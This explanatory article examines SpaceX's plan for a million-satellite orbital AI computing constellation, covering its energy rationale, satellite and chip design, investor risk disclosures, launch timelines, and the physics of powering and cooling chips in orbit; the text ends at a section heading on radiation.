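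SEC staff often ask companies to support or soften claims like these, though SpaceX's lawyers could have made the changes unprompted. SpaceX kept its boldest statements about orbit. In both versions it called itself "the only company capable of building orbital AI compute at scale" and described launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year. In June it added a plainer warning that orbital computing and several other projects "may not achieve commercial viability".

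## What is the million-satellite plan, and why put AI computing in orbit?

SpaceX's case for putting AI computing in orbit starts with electricity. AI companies want to add computers faster than power companies can connect them, and a satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time. In its June prospectus, SpaceX pointed out that US electricity generation grew by an average of only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023. Growth has since picked up but stayed below 3% a year through 2025, about half China's rate. Demand for AI has risen far faster. Nvidia (2026), which sells most of the AI chips and so has an interest in a high figure, put this year's growth in token use at more than 35-fold.

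A company building a large data center on the ground first has to find power for it. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* put the wait for a grid connection at five to eight years in the United States and Europe, and noted that regulators are looking harder at cooling systems that use a lot of water. The company also needs land and local permits, and residents who worry about noise, pollution or their power bills can delay or stop a project. A satellite has no nearby residents to object, and a single federal license covers all of Starmind.

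SpaceX also said, correctly, that solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, and a satellite that almost never enters the Earth's shadow can collect it around the clock. Manufacturers rate panels on Earth in sunlight of 1,000 watts per square meter, but a solar farm in a sunny part of the United States averages only about a quarter of its rated output over a year because of night, clouds and the angle of the Sun. That average is equivalent to 250 watts per square meter, so the panel in orbit gets about 5.4 times as much. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, gave a range of five to eight times.

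The steadiness of solar power in orbit may matter more than the amount. A solar-powered data center on the ground needs large batteries or a gas plant for the night, while a satellite in near-constant sunlight needs only a small battery.

### How hard is the limit on Earth?

The 15 flat years are weaker evidence than they look. Utilities generate what their customers use, and US demand barely grew in that period, partly because lighting, appliances and factories became more efficient, so power companies had little reason to build. Supply is now rising with demand, though slowly compared with what AI companies want. The data center contractor Introl equated 100 gigawatts with 20% of US electricity consumption, which implies that the country uses about 500 gigawatts on average. Growth of just under 3% adds less than 15 gigawatts a year for all uses, including air conditioning and electric cars.

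However, AI companies do not have to wait for the grid. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis by the research nonprofit Forethought, argued that energy is not a fundamental limit on AI. Gas turbines have backlogs of several years, but manufacturers can expand, and data centers can operate without the grid on a mix of gas, solar power and batteries if their owners pay more. ABI Research, which considers energy the biggest problem facing AI, reported that the largest cloud companies already rely on their own gas turbines at new sites.

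Data-center operators can afford to pay more for electricity because it is a small part of their total cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US industry pays, a megawatt of computers uses about $700,000 of electricity a year, or $3.5 million over five years. SpaceX's AI segment has spent about $20 million per megawatt on its data centers, most of it probably on chips. If the price of power doubled, the five-year total for the data center and its electricity would rise by only about 15%. For the same reason, free sunlight in orbit would save SpaceX relatively little. Orbit is worth more to SpaceX if it gets computers running sooner.

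But SpaceX already builds data centers very quickly on the ground. It had the first cluster of computers running in 122 days at Colossus and 91 days at Colossus II, compared with what it said was an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. At Colossus, it took over an empty factory and ran portable gas turbines until more grid power arrived, and local groups objected to the exhaust. SpaceX presented the two projects as proof of its skill, but they are also good evidence that a determined company can still get around the limits on Earth, with some harm to the people who live nearby.

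The water argument for orbital data centers is weaker than the power argument, because a company can save water far more easily with closed-loop cooling on the ground. Many data centers use large amounts of water because they cool by evaporation. A closed-loop system instead circulates the same liquid past the chips and releases the heat to the outside air, so it needs little water after the first fill. These systems can use more electricity, especially in hot weather, but they are widely used, and in 2024 Microsoft adopted a design without evaporation for its new data centers. The power plants that supply a data center may still use water.

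The limits on Earth mostly add delay and cost, so to gain an advantage, SpaceX has to launch computers faster or more cheaply than its rivals can build gas plants and solar farms. It would also still need AI chips, which its Starmind web page lists as one of three constraints it must overcome, along with power and the mass it can launch. A chip shortage would limit computing in orbit as much as in a Memphis data center.

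### Shells, lasers and sunlight

In its January application to the FCC, SpaceX asked for altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. Scientific American noted that the company gave few details of the satellites' size, cost or exact orbits, though it described the altitudes as "largely unused". In November, the FCC licensed altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, about a third of the range SpaceX requested (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

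SpaceX planned to arrange the satellites in shells, which are layers of orbits at similar altitudes. Each shell would be up to 50 kilometers thick, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites*, an analysis on an engineering society's blog. The original altitude range had room for 30 shells of that thickness, and the licensed range has room for ten. If SpaceX launched the full million, those ten shells would hold an average of 100,000 satellites each, about ten times as many as Starlink has in total.

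The application covered two kinds of orbit:

| | Sun-synchronous orbits | 30-degree orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Close to both poles | Between 30° north and 30° south |
| Sunlight | More than 99% of the time | Interrupted by the Earth's shadow on most or all orbits |
| Intended work | Constant computing | Peaks in demand |

SpaceX may have assigned peak demand to the satellites in 30-degree orbits because they have full power when they pass over the daytime side of the Earth, where most of their users would be at work. Demand for AI partly follows the Sun, since people ask more questions when they are awake. This makes the plan more sensible than SpaceWar, a military space news site, allowed. The site found the division of work almost meaningless for a data center, arguing that the need for computing does not follow the line between day and night. It thought the plan looked more like a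 power grid, with some satellites supplying a steady base and others the peaks.

The satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser, with each other and with Starlink. Lasers can carry more data than radio and do not use scarce radio frequencies. Starlink satellites already use lasers to pass traffic to each other, and they would carry the data-center satellites' traffic to and from ground stations. SpaceX therefore already has much of the network it needs, which a new rival would have to build or rent.

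### AI1: one rack per satellite

Musk presented the first detailed design, AI1, in a 30-minute video shortly before the June IPO. With its solar arrays unfolded, the satellite is 70 meters across, wider than a Boeing 747, and 20 meters tall. It can supply its computers with 120 kilowatts continuously and 150 kilowatts at peak, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). It would fly at an altitude of about 600 kilometers.

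Musk compared that to the power draw of one Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of servers rated at 140 kilowatts. A large AI data center has thousands of such racks. Each AI1 satellite is therefore one rack with its own power supply, cooling system, communications and engine. The comparison is a little generous, because AI1 can sustain only 120 kilowatts.

Pumps would move liquid coolant from the chips to as much as 110 square meters of radiators, which unfold in space and give off the heat as infrared light. SpaceX included backup pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, because a single puncture could otherwise drain the coolant and end the satellite's working life.

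Much of the rest, including the solar arrays and parts of the cooling system, comes from Starlink V3, the next generation of SpaceX's internet satellites. Ian Dahl, a SpaceX engineer, called AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite because it does not need the large antennas that send internet signals to customers. That is fair for the communications equipment, but AI1, unlike a Starlink satellite, has to cool a rack of AI chips.

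SpaceX can change the computers from one batch of satellites to the next. *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the design lets different chipmakers supply the processors. Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, said the first satellites would use Nvidia hardware and later ones would probably use radiation-resistant chips from Terafab. SpaceX would have to launch a new satellite to replace old chips, which the owner of a data center on the ground can swap out in place.

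Szondy gave the size of the satellites in the November license as 70 to 75 meters, slightly larger than the June design. SpaceX still has to improve the satellites' specific power, or watts per kilogram. Its plan to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year with a million tons of satellites assumes more than 100 kilowatts per ton, but AI1 has about 70. AI1 satellites with 100 gigawatts of computing would weigh about 1.4 million tons.

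### Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer it is designing with SpaceX for these satellites. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage the work. The Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's current rack for data centers on the ground, has the same number of each.

Nvidia wants the orbital version, Kyber Galaxy, to have a third of the ground rack's mass and volume. Kyber Galaxy replaces the cables that connect the ground rack's GPUs with a midplane, a board down the middle that 18 blades of processors and nine blades of network switches plug directly into. This saves space and removes connections that could shake loose during launch.

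GeekRadar pointed out in *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) that the one-third targets apply only to the computer. A satellite also needs solar arrays, radiators and communications equipment that a ground rack does not carry. These add mass and volume, so the targets do not show that the whole satellite will be light.

Nvidia gave the computer's peak performance as 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a very low-precision number format that works well for running AI models. GeekRadar noted that Nvidia published no result for sustained performance on a working satellite, where heat could force the chips to slow down and radiation could interrupt them. Power could also limit performance. The GB300 rack also has 72 GPUs, from an older generation that uses less power, and its power rating is already above what AI1 can sustain. SpaceX will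 probably have to enlarge the satellite's power supply or run the Rubin chips below full speed.

Nvidia described Kyber Galaxy as a reference architecture, a shared design that other space companies can also build on. If the computers work in orbit, SpaceX's advantage over those companies will come from its rockets, factories and laser network.

### A question from a phone

Suppose someone in Nairobi asks Grok a question on a phone connected to a Starlink dish at home. The dish sends the question to a Starlink satellite about 550 kilometers overhead, which takes about two milliseconds. Lasers then pass it from satellite to satellite until it reaches a data-center satellite with the right model loaded and capacity free.

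That satellite may be far away. The sun-synchronous orbits with the most sunlight follow the line between day and night, where it is dawn or dusk on the ground. That line is a quarter of the way around the world from a place where the Sun is directly overhead, about 11,000 kilometers at this height. Light covers that distance in about 37 milliseconds.

The model on the satellite processes the question and generates its answer one token at a time. Each token goes back by laser to a Starlink satellite over Nairobi, down to the dish and on to the phone. The travel time there and back is about 80 milliseconds. The actual delay is somewhat longer because each satellite on the way takes time to forward the data and the path is not perfectly direct. A model often needs several seconds for a full answer, so the user would hardly notice the delay. A satellite in a 30-degree orbit could be much closer.

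If the user had an ordinary phone connection instead, the question would travel over the internet to a Starlink ground station and then up to a satellite. Either way, it would use very little of the network's capacity, since a page of text is only a few thousand bytes. Video would use far more. SpaceX plans for each Starlink V3 satellite to be able to send a terabit (a trillion bits) per second to the ground.

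### Why answering questions suits satellites better than training

Inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests, divides easily among separate machines. The 72 GPUs in one Kyber Galaxy have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up only about half a terabyte in Nvidia's low-precision format, so each satellite can hold a full copy and answer requests without contacting the others. If a satellite fails, its users have to ask again, and the network sends them to another. SpaceX plans to adapt the software that manages its Starlink fleet for this purpose.

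Training a large model is different because thousands of chips have to work together on the same model. In the standard method, each group of chips processes part of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and repeat the process thousands of times. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes for each change, every group has to share at least two terabytes at each step. Sending that much data at a terabit per second takes 16 seconds, and the chips may be mostly idle during that time. SpaceX expects future versions of Grok to have several trillion parameters.

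On the ground, engineers solve this by packing the chips into one site and joining them with many short, fast cables. Satellites hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart cannot have comparable connections. They could share results less often, which has worked in some training runs on Earth, or fly very close together. Google chose close formations for Project Suncatcher, the AI satellite plan it announced in November 2025. Starcloud has already trained a small language model in orbit, but it used a single satellite, which avoided the problem.

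Accounts conflict on whether SpaceX intends to run inference in orbit. SpaceX's prospectus names inference as an example of suitable work, and Nvidia's December announcement also describes it. However, ABI Research reported that Musk had ruled out inference in orbit and wanted to use the satellites for training, which can tolerate delays. The prospectus and the announcement are the better guide, because SpaceX is legally responsible for what it told investors and the announcement is recent. A delay of 80 milliseconds also wouldn't rule out a chatbot, though it would matter more for a few uses that need an almost instant reaction, such as controlling a robot.

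AI agents that work on a task for hours would suit the satellites even better than a chatbot would, since nobody is waiting for each word. The same is true of large batches of documents that a company needs processed by the next morning.

The satellites could also process data that other satellites collect. An Earth-observation satellite takes many more pictures than it can easily send down, and clouds spoil a lot of them. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 already picks out cloudy images on board. GeekRadar gave the example of a flood, where a satellite could send rescuers a small map of the affected area first and the full pictures later. This is the clearest reason to compute in orbit, because the data is already there. But existing satellites do much of this work with small onboard chips, and all of it would need far fewer than a million racks, so nearly all the work for a fleet that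 size would have to be sent up from Earth.

### A million satellites in gigawatts

Each AI1 satellite can sustain 120 kilowatts of computing and peak at 150 kilowatts, so one million of them would sustain 120 gigawatts and peak at 150 gigawatts. The sustained figure is the better one to compare with a data center that runs all day.

The world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, which works out to an average of 47 gigawatts. Their installed capacity is larger because few run at full load. Industry estimates put it at around 100 gigawatts in 2025, and companies have added a lot since then. The full constellation would still have more computing power than all the data centers that existed when SpaceX applied for it. It would draw about a quarter as much power as the United States uses.

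SpaceX suggested to the FCC that computing in orbit could one day use more electricity than the entire US economy. That would take more than four million satellites at 120 kilowatts each, four times the number in the license. SpaceX would therefore need either much more powerful satellites or permission for more of them.

A fleet of the size SpaceX has shown it can launch would have far less capacity than the full million satellites. Starlink had about 9,600 satellites at the end of March, nearly seven years after SpaceX began launching them in large numbers. The same number of AI1 satellites would sustain about 1.2 gigawatts. About 8,300 would sustain one gigawatt, roughly the capacity of Colossus and Colossus II this spring.

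## What did SpaceX warn investors about its orbital data centers?

On April 21, 2026, while SpaceX's draft prospectus was still confidential, Reuters published an excerpt from its risk factors. According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), SpaceX said its work on orbital computing and on industry in space was "in early stages", relied on unproven technologies, and "may not achieve commercial viability". Three months earlier, at the World Economic Forum, Musk had called building AI data centers in space "a no-brainer".

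Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, since Musk can expect a project to succeed and still have to disclose that it might fail. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* treated them as a contradiction. They do differ widely in confidence, and in April investors could read only a few sentences of the more cautious account.

The warning is also less precise than the headlines suggested, because one sentence covered both orbital computing and industry on the Moon and other planets, which is much harder. By June, SpaceX had added "human augmentation systems" and flights to Mars to the list. It had also added that some of these projects needed "technologies that do not exist", without saying which projects. That phrase fits a Mars settlement better than a satellite built largely from Starlink parts.

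### What the warnings are for

Risk factors matter more as legal protection in an IPO than at other times. A 1995 US law shields listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they label the forecasts and attach meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover IPOs. Buyers in an IPO can also sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them.

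SpaceX therefore has to rely on an older principle from the courts, under which a specific warning next to a forecast can defeat a claim that the forecast misled investors. Judges give vague warnings much less weight, so a company's lawyers have reason to be specific about the dangers they take most seriously.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* pointed out that IPO risk lists often include even "Acts of God" such as bad weather. SpaceX's most informative warnings are specific enough that no other satellite company could have written them, and several describe the company's present position as well as what might go wrong later.

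Musk's remarks in January and February fall under different rules. National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) explained that the SEC restricts "gun-jumping", which means promoting a company's shares before investors can read the full prospectus. But the SEC generally exempts company statements made more than 30 days before filing if they do not mention the offering. Musk made his remarks well before that 30-day period.

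### Untested hardware that is hard to repair

Most of the space hazards SpaceX described in its June filing apply to any satellite operator: launch vibration, temperature swings, radiation, solar storms and tiny meteoroids. But it added that neither it nor anyone else had "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", and that the effects of space on such equipment were untested. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because Starcloud had already trained a small language model on a satellite. SpaceX probably meant computing on a commercial scale, which nobody had tried.

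SpaceX also warned that computers in orbit "will not be easily repaired or upgraded", so a failed part could mean a permanent loss of capacity. SpaceX plans to test the hardware heavily before launch to find early failures. Moving work to healthy satellites would keep the service running but would not restore the lost capacity.

In a less noticed warning, SpaceX said the satellites have shorter useful lives than the computers they carry, so it may have to throw away computers that still work. If a set of chips could earn money for six years but its satellite lasted only five, each year of use would have to cover a fifth of the chips' cost instead of a sixth.

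SpaceX does not usually insure its satellites or rockets, so it would bear the whole cost of a failed launch. A Starship carrying 100 tons of satellites like the June AI1 design would hold about seven megawatts of computers. SpaceX has spent about $20 million per megawatt on its data centers on the ground, probably most of it on chips, so one failure could destroy around $100 million of hardware.

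### Starship and chips

SpaceX warned in its risk factors that "AI compute satellites at scale need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling." That requires recovering both stages of Starship and flying them again quickly. When SpaceX filed, the rocket had not yet carried a payload to orbit. SpaceX said it could still launch early AI satellites without full reuse, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

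SpaceX said frequent launches would also require more land, more launch sites and its own fuel plants. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules did not allow Starship to return from orbit to its launch site, so SpaceX would need a waiver. It would also need enough electricity for its factories and launch sites, so the plan would add to demand for power on Earth even though it was meant to get around shortages there.

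SpaceX also said that orbital AI at scale would take "significantly more" chips "than are currently available to us". It buys its GPUs without long-term contracts, from suppliers that also serve its competitors. The planned Terafab chip project is meant to fill the gap, but SpaceX warned that its partners, Tesla and Intel, had no obligation to stay and that it might not be able to get enough chips elsewhere.

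This warning applies to the full plan but hardly to the first satellites, because each satellite needs 72 GPUs and SpaceX already rents out hundreds of thousands.

### Licenses, debris and money

In June, SpaceX had no license for the constellation and warned that it might not get the approvals it needed on acceptable terms, or at all. The FCC has since granted the main approval. SpaceX still depends on FAA approval for launches and on international coordination of the radio frequencies it uses.

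SpaceX blamed much of the danger from debris on other operators with less careful practices. It also said that a cyberattack or other hostile act could disable many of its satellites and set off a chain of collisions that made its orbits unusable "for an extended period". It added that some governments might make satellite operators strictly liable for damage in orbit, much as US law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites.

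SpaceX said less about how often its own AI satellites might break down. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that the satellites looked larger and more complicated than Starlink's, which makes them bigger targets, and that their elaborate cooling systems give them more ways to fail. If 1% of a million satellites failed in orbit, SpaceX would have 10,000 dead ones, more than the Starlink fleet at the end of March.

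SpaceX's financial warnings are the closest to boilerplate. The company said that Starship, orbital AI and its Moon and Mars projects would need significant additional capital, that its spending estimates could be wrong, and that selling more shares would dilute existing holders. It owed $29.1 billion at the end of March. It did not estimate the constellation's cost in these warnings, but it expected to spend heavily for years before its AI products and space projects became profitable, "which may never occur".

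### If power on Earth stops being scarce

SpaceX also described two ways the business could fail even if the satellites worked. In one, a breakthrough on the ground, such as cheaper nuclear power, removes much of the advantage of solar energy in orbit. In the other, demand for AI grows more slowly than expected and existing data centers can meet it.

SpaceX understated the first danger, because orbital data centers could lose much of their appeal even without a breakthrough if manufacturers of gas turbines, solar panels and batteries increase production quickly enough.

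The second danger looks smaller than it did in June. By the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue was nine times its first-quarter level, partly because other AI companies were short of computers. That is good evidence of demand today, but the constellation would need customers well into the 2030s.

### Confident claims in the same filing

SpaceX made much bolder statements elsewhere in the June document, mostly in the summary at the front.

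| Subject | Claim | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | SpaceX has "already accomplished the key technical challenges" | The effects of space on AI hardware are untested |
| Cost | Orbital data centers can "eventually achieve a lower cost" than those on the ground | The project may never become profitable |
| Launching 100 gigawatts a year | Starship's full reusability puts SpaceX in a position to launch the mass required | The timeline may be "difficult or impossible to determine" |
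| Chips | Terafab should ease future shortages | Terafab may fail, and its partners can leave |

SpaceX's engineering claim is the hardest to reconcile with its warning to investors. SpaceX limited the claim to the challenges of turning internet satellites into AI satellites, and it does have years of experience with lasers, mass production and running a large fleet. But it had not shown in orbit that it could cool a rack of AI chips or protect the chips from radiation.

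The claim is also about the past. Warnings about the future protect a company less for statements about the past than for forecasts, so that wording exposes SpaceX to more legal risk than its launch dates do.

SpaceX went further in its list of ten "historic milestones", which ends with the claim that only SpaceX can build orbital AI compute at scale. The other nine entries each have a year, such as 2015 for the first rocket landing, but this one has none because it describes something SpaceX has not done. CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted a version of the claim from the IPO documents, that SpaceX was the only company with "a commercially viable path" to building orbital AI compute at scale.

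That wording is in tension with the warning that the project may not be commercially viable. SpaceX could defend both by saying that it has a path its rivals lack but may still not succeed. Its lead in rockets and satellites makes the claimed advantage over rivals plausible, though Starcloud, Google and Blue Origin all have orbital computing programs.

### When will the first satellites fly?

| Date of statement | Who | Promise | Tests or commercial service? |
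|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Musk | Space will be the cheapest place for AI in two to three years, so by January 2029 at the latest | Commercial, since it is a claim about cost |
| May 20 | SpaceX, in its public prospectus | Deployment begins "as early as 2028" | Not specified |
| June 9 | SpaceX executives, according to people at investor meetings | Tests in orbit by the end of 2027 | Tests |
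| August 24 | Musk | First launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale in 2028" | Not specified for the launch; scale implies service |

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and its finance chief, Johnsen, told investors that the first satellites would be demonstrators to prove the technology before a wider commercial rollout, according to two people who attended a meeting at Goldman Sachs. Their account comes from a June Reuters report, reposted in Awesome Capital's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI* (2026). One attendee thought the 2028 date in the prospectus left room for delays to Starship or satellite production. SpaceX did not immediately comment.

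Ehsan (2026) overstates the gap between the launch dates in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* by arguing that Musk's August schedule and the one in the prospectus differ by at least a year. A launch in December 2027 would come only weeks before 2028, and if it carried a test satellite, SpaceX could still begin its real deployment in 2028, as the prospectus says.

SpaceX told investors that it might begin deploying orbital data centers in 2028, while Musk promised significant scale that same year. Ehsan noted that the company's planned $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana would not host a launch until 2029 at the earliest, so any large-scale deployment in 2028 would have to launch from other sites.

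Musk's January promise is the most demanding in the table. To fulfill it, SpaceX would have to make orbital data centers cheaper than ground ones, which it says requires a fully reusable Starship. A few test satellites in 2027 would not be enough. In the prospectus, SpaceX said only that orbit could "eventually" become cheaper "over time".

SpaceX was also still changing the satellite in August. Ehsan said its computer would use 175 kilowatts on average and up to 250 at peak, whereas the June design could supply 120 on average and 150 at peak. At the new average, a million satellites would use 175 gigawatts instead of 120.

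Musk made the August forecast after the IPO, when the 1995 safe harbor could apply to SpaceX. An investor who sued over the forecast might have to prove that Musk knew it was false. SpaceX had no such protection for its prospectus, which probably helps explain why the date there was vaguer.

### Complaints and the SEC's review

SEC staff examined SpaceX's filing unusually closely. *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026), an analysis of the letters that the SEC released on July 13, reports that the staff's first letter had 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 IPOs. Large and complicated companies tend to get more comments, and Coinbase received 55 in 2020. *Post-mortem* lists risk factors, user numbers, shareholder rights, the useful lives of equipment and taxes among the areas that SpaceX changed in response, but it does not mention orbital computing by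 name in that list.

The teachers' union AFT (2026), worried about its members' retirement savings, asked the SEC in a May letter to look into SpaceX's disclosures, citing the Reuters report on orbital data centers. On June 9, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the agency to delay the offering because of concerns about valuation, disclosure and governance (*Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO*). The shares began trading three days later as planned. After the listing, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about what SpaceX had left out about xAI (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). In the complaint, the group questioned whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for a loss in value.

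An investor who felt misled about the satellites would have trouble bringing a case. The bylaws limit class actions, and the National Law Review noted that SpaceX expanded its disclosures on arbitration between the March draft and the public filing. Arbitration is usually private, so the public might never learn of a dispute over the satellite forecasts.

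## Can satellites power, cool and protect AI chips?

A satellite can power and cool a rack of AI chips. Physics sets a minimum size for its solar panels and radiators, and a large rocket can carry both. SpaceX's harder tasks are to make the panels and radiators light enough and to keep the chips working for years despite radiation, with no technician to repair them. The Miami Herald reported that Musk called an AI satellite "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links, which is a fair list of the hardware but doesn't address radiation or repair.

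### 600 square meters of solar panel

Sunlight in orbit provides 1,361 watts per square meter, but solar cells turn only part of it into electricity. Quartz (2026) put the output of AI1's panels at 250 watts per square meter, an efficiency of about 18%. At that output, the satellite needs 600 square meters of panels, more than the area of two tennis courts, to supply its peak power of 150 kilowatts.

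In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) give 407 watts per square meter for the newest gallium arsenide panels on the International Space Station. Panels that efficient would shrink the array to about 370 square meters. They very roughly estimate that these panels cost $50 to $100 a watt and that the silicon panels they expect on Starlink V3 cost $10 to $30. One satellite's array would therefore cost $7.5 million to $15 million with gallium arsenide or $1.5 million to $4.5 million with silicon, so silicon makes sense for a fleet of thousands.

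A solar array also delivers less than its rated power. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows 5% to 12% for losses in converting and distributing the power, and another 5% to 25% for aging by the end of the satellite's life. At the midpoint of both ranges, an aged 150-kilowatt array would deliver about 117 kilowatts. AI1's computers are supposed to average 120 kilowatts, and the pumps and lasers need power too. Unless SpaceX's rating already allows for aging, the company would have to slow the chips in the satellite's last years.

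The Earth's shadow is a bigger problem. On an ordinary orbit at 600 kilometers, a satellite can spend 35 of every 97 minutes in the dark. To keep the chips running, it would need a battery weighing roughly a ton, by Turyshev's formula, and a solar array about 64% larger to charge it. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, which implies that the entire satellite weighs about two tons.

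Nearly every design uses a sun-synchronous orbit along the line between day and night to keep the satellites in sunlight most of the time. A satellite in such an orbit at 600 kilometers still passes through Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit during three months of the year. It would have sunlight about 96% of the time, compared with the 99% in SpaceX's application, which also covered much higher orbits. To handle the time in shadow, the satellite can carry a smaller battery than most other low orbits would require, or SpaceX can pause the chips.

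### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A data center on the ground passes that heat to air or water, but a satellite has to radiate it away as infrared light, at a rate that depends on the area and temperature of its radiators:

heat lost = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Heat is measured in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. At 330 kelvins (57°C), a panel with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning it radiates 90% as much heat as a perfect radiator, sheds about 605 watts per square meter from each side. A satellite with 150 kilowatts of heat therefore needs about 124 square meters of two-sided panel.

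Because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. But radiators also absorb sunlight, light reflected from the Earth and the Earth's own infrared glow, so they have to be larger to compensate. Turyshev calculated that a panel has to be 25% larger if it absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits, and 67% larger if it absorbs two-fifths.

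| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per side, W/m² | Panel for 150 kW, no absorbed heat | Panel for 150 kW, one-fifth absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27°C | 413 | 181 m² | 227 m² |
| 45°C | 522 | 144 m² | 180 m² |
| 57°C | 605 | 124 m² | 155 m² |
| 77°C | 766 | 98 m² | 122 m² |
| 97°C | 956 | 78 m² | 98 m² |

AI1 has up to 110 square meters of radiator. This must be the area of one side of panels that radiate from both sides, because if it included both sides, the radiator would have to run hotter than the chips can tolerate. If the radiator absorbs a fifth as much heat as it emits, it would run at about 67°C under AI1's sustained load of 120 kilowatts and 86°C at peak load.

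Musk has said that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 kelvins, or 97°C. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) used that as the radiator temperature and found that even cooling without pumps looked plausible for 100 kilowatts. That assumption is too generous, because heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator has to be cooler than the coolant and the coolant cooler than the chips.

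According to Gaalema and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin GPU takes coolant at 45°C, which keeps the chip at 85°C to 90°C. They estimate that coolant can reach about 60°C before the GPU must slow down to stay below Nvidia's limit of 105°C. Compared with 45°C coolant, the GPU would already run 14% slower and use 29% more energy per token at 60°C, and would run 43% slower and use 51% more energy per token at 85°C. These are untested extrapolations, but they suggest that AI1's radiator is too small for Rubin chips at full power. A radiator at 45°C would need about 144 square meters for the sustained load, a third more than AI1 has, which SpaceX can add if it accepts the extra mass.

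The Space Station's main cooling system is rated to remove about 70 kilowatts through roughly 475 square meters of radiator, or about 150 watts per square meter. AI1 would shed more than seven times as much per square meter. Most of the difference comes from temperature. The station's cooling loop runs only a few degrees above freezing, where a panel emits less than half as much heat as at 67°C and absorbed heat cancels a larger share of that emission. The station's lower figure therefore doesn't rule out AI1's radiators, but nobody has flown a system that cools this much computing.

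### How light can it be?

Published designs differ by about a factor of ten in how much a satellite must weigh to supply a kilowatt of computing.

| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Turyshev's one-megawatt case | 34–59 |
| SpaceX's AI1 | About 14 |
| Gaalema and colleagues' integrated panels | About 9 |
| A tethered chain of small computers | About 5 |

Turyshev's case has 5,640 square meters of solar array and 2,500 square meters of radiating surface, and allows for aging and absorbed heat. The arrays alone make AI1's figure look ambitious. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Starlink V3's panels produce 50 watts per kilogram. At that rate, 150 kilowatts of panels would weigh three tons, more than the whole AI1 satellite. The best arrays in the spacecraft survey that Turyshev uses reach 165 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 0.9 tons. SpaceX has to come close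 to that output per kilogram with arrays that it says derive from Starlink V3.

Gaalema and colleagues save mass by combining power, computing and cooling in one panel. Each panel is 1.7 meters square, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips that use a kilowatt in between. Water in the radiator boils next to the chips and condenses across the rest of the panel, which spreads the heat without pumps and keeps the chips near 40°C. A satellite of 16,000 panels would be 2.2 kilometers long, supply 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tons. It would fit in one Starship, but almost every part would have to be custom-made.

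*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lightest design, with thousands of two-kilowatt computers strung along cables that hang toward the Earth. Gravity pulls harder on the lower end and orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the chain stays taut without a rigid frame. The solar panels form a shallow V, and the faint pressure of sunlight turns them back toward the Sun if they drift. In a simulation of a chain of 101 computers, a 0.1-gram meteoroid hit the edge of a panel at 11 kilometers per second. After an hour or two, the chain was swinging by no more than about 0.3 degrees.

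The radiators in that design weigh about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, well below the 2 to 10 that Turyshev allows, which includes protection against punctures. The chance that a radiator avoids punctures falls exponentially with its area and its years in orbit, so an operator has to divide a large one into sections with valves between them, which adds mass. Bargatin and colleagues can reply that a puncture in their chain disables only one small computer out of thousands. That is a good answer for inference, but it does not show that anyone can build such thin radiators and get them to orbit intact.

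### Flipped bits and slow damage

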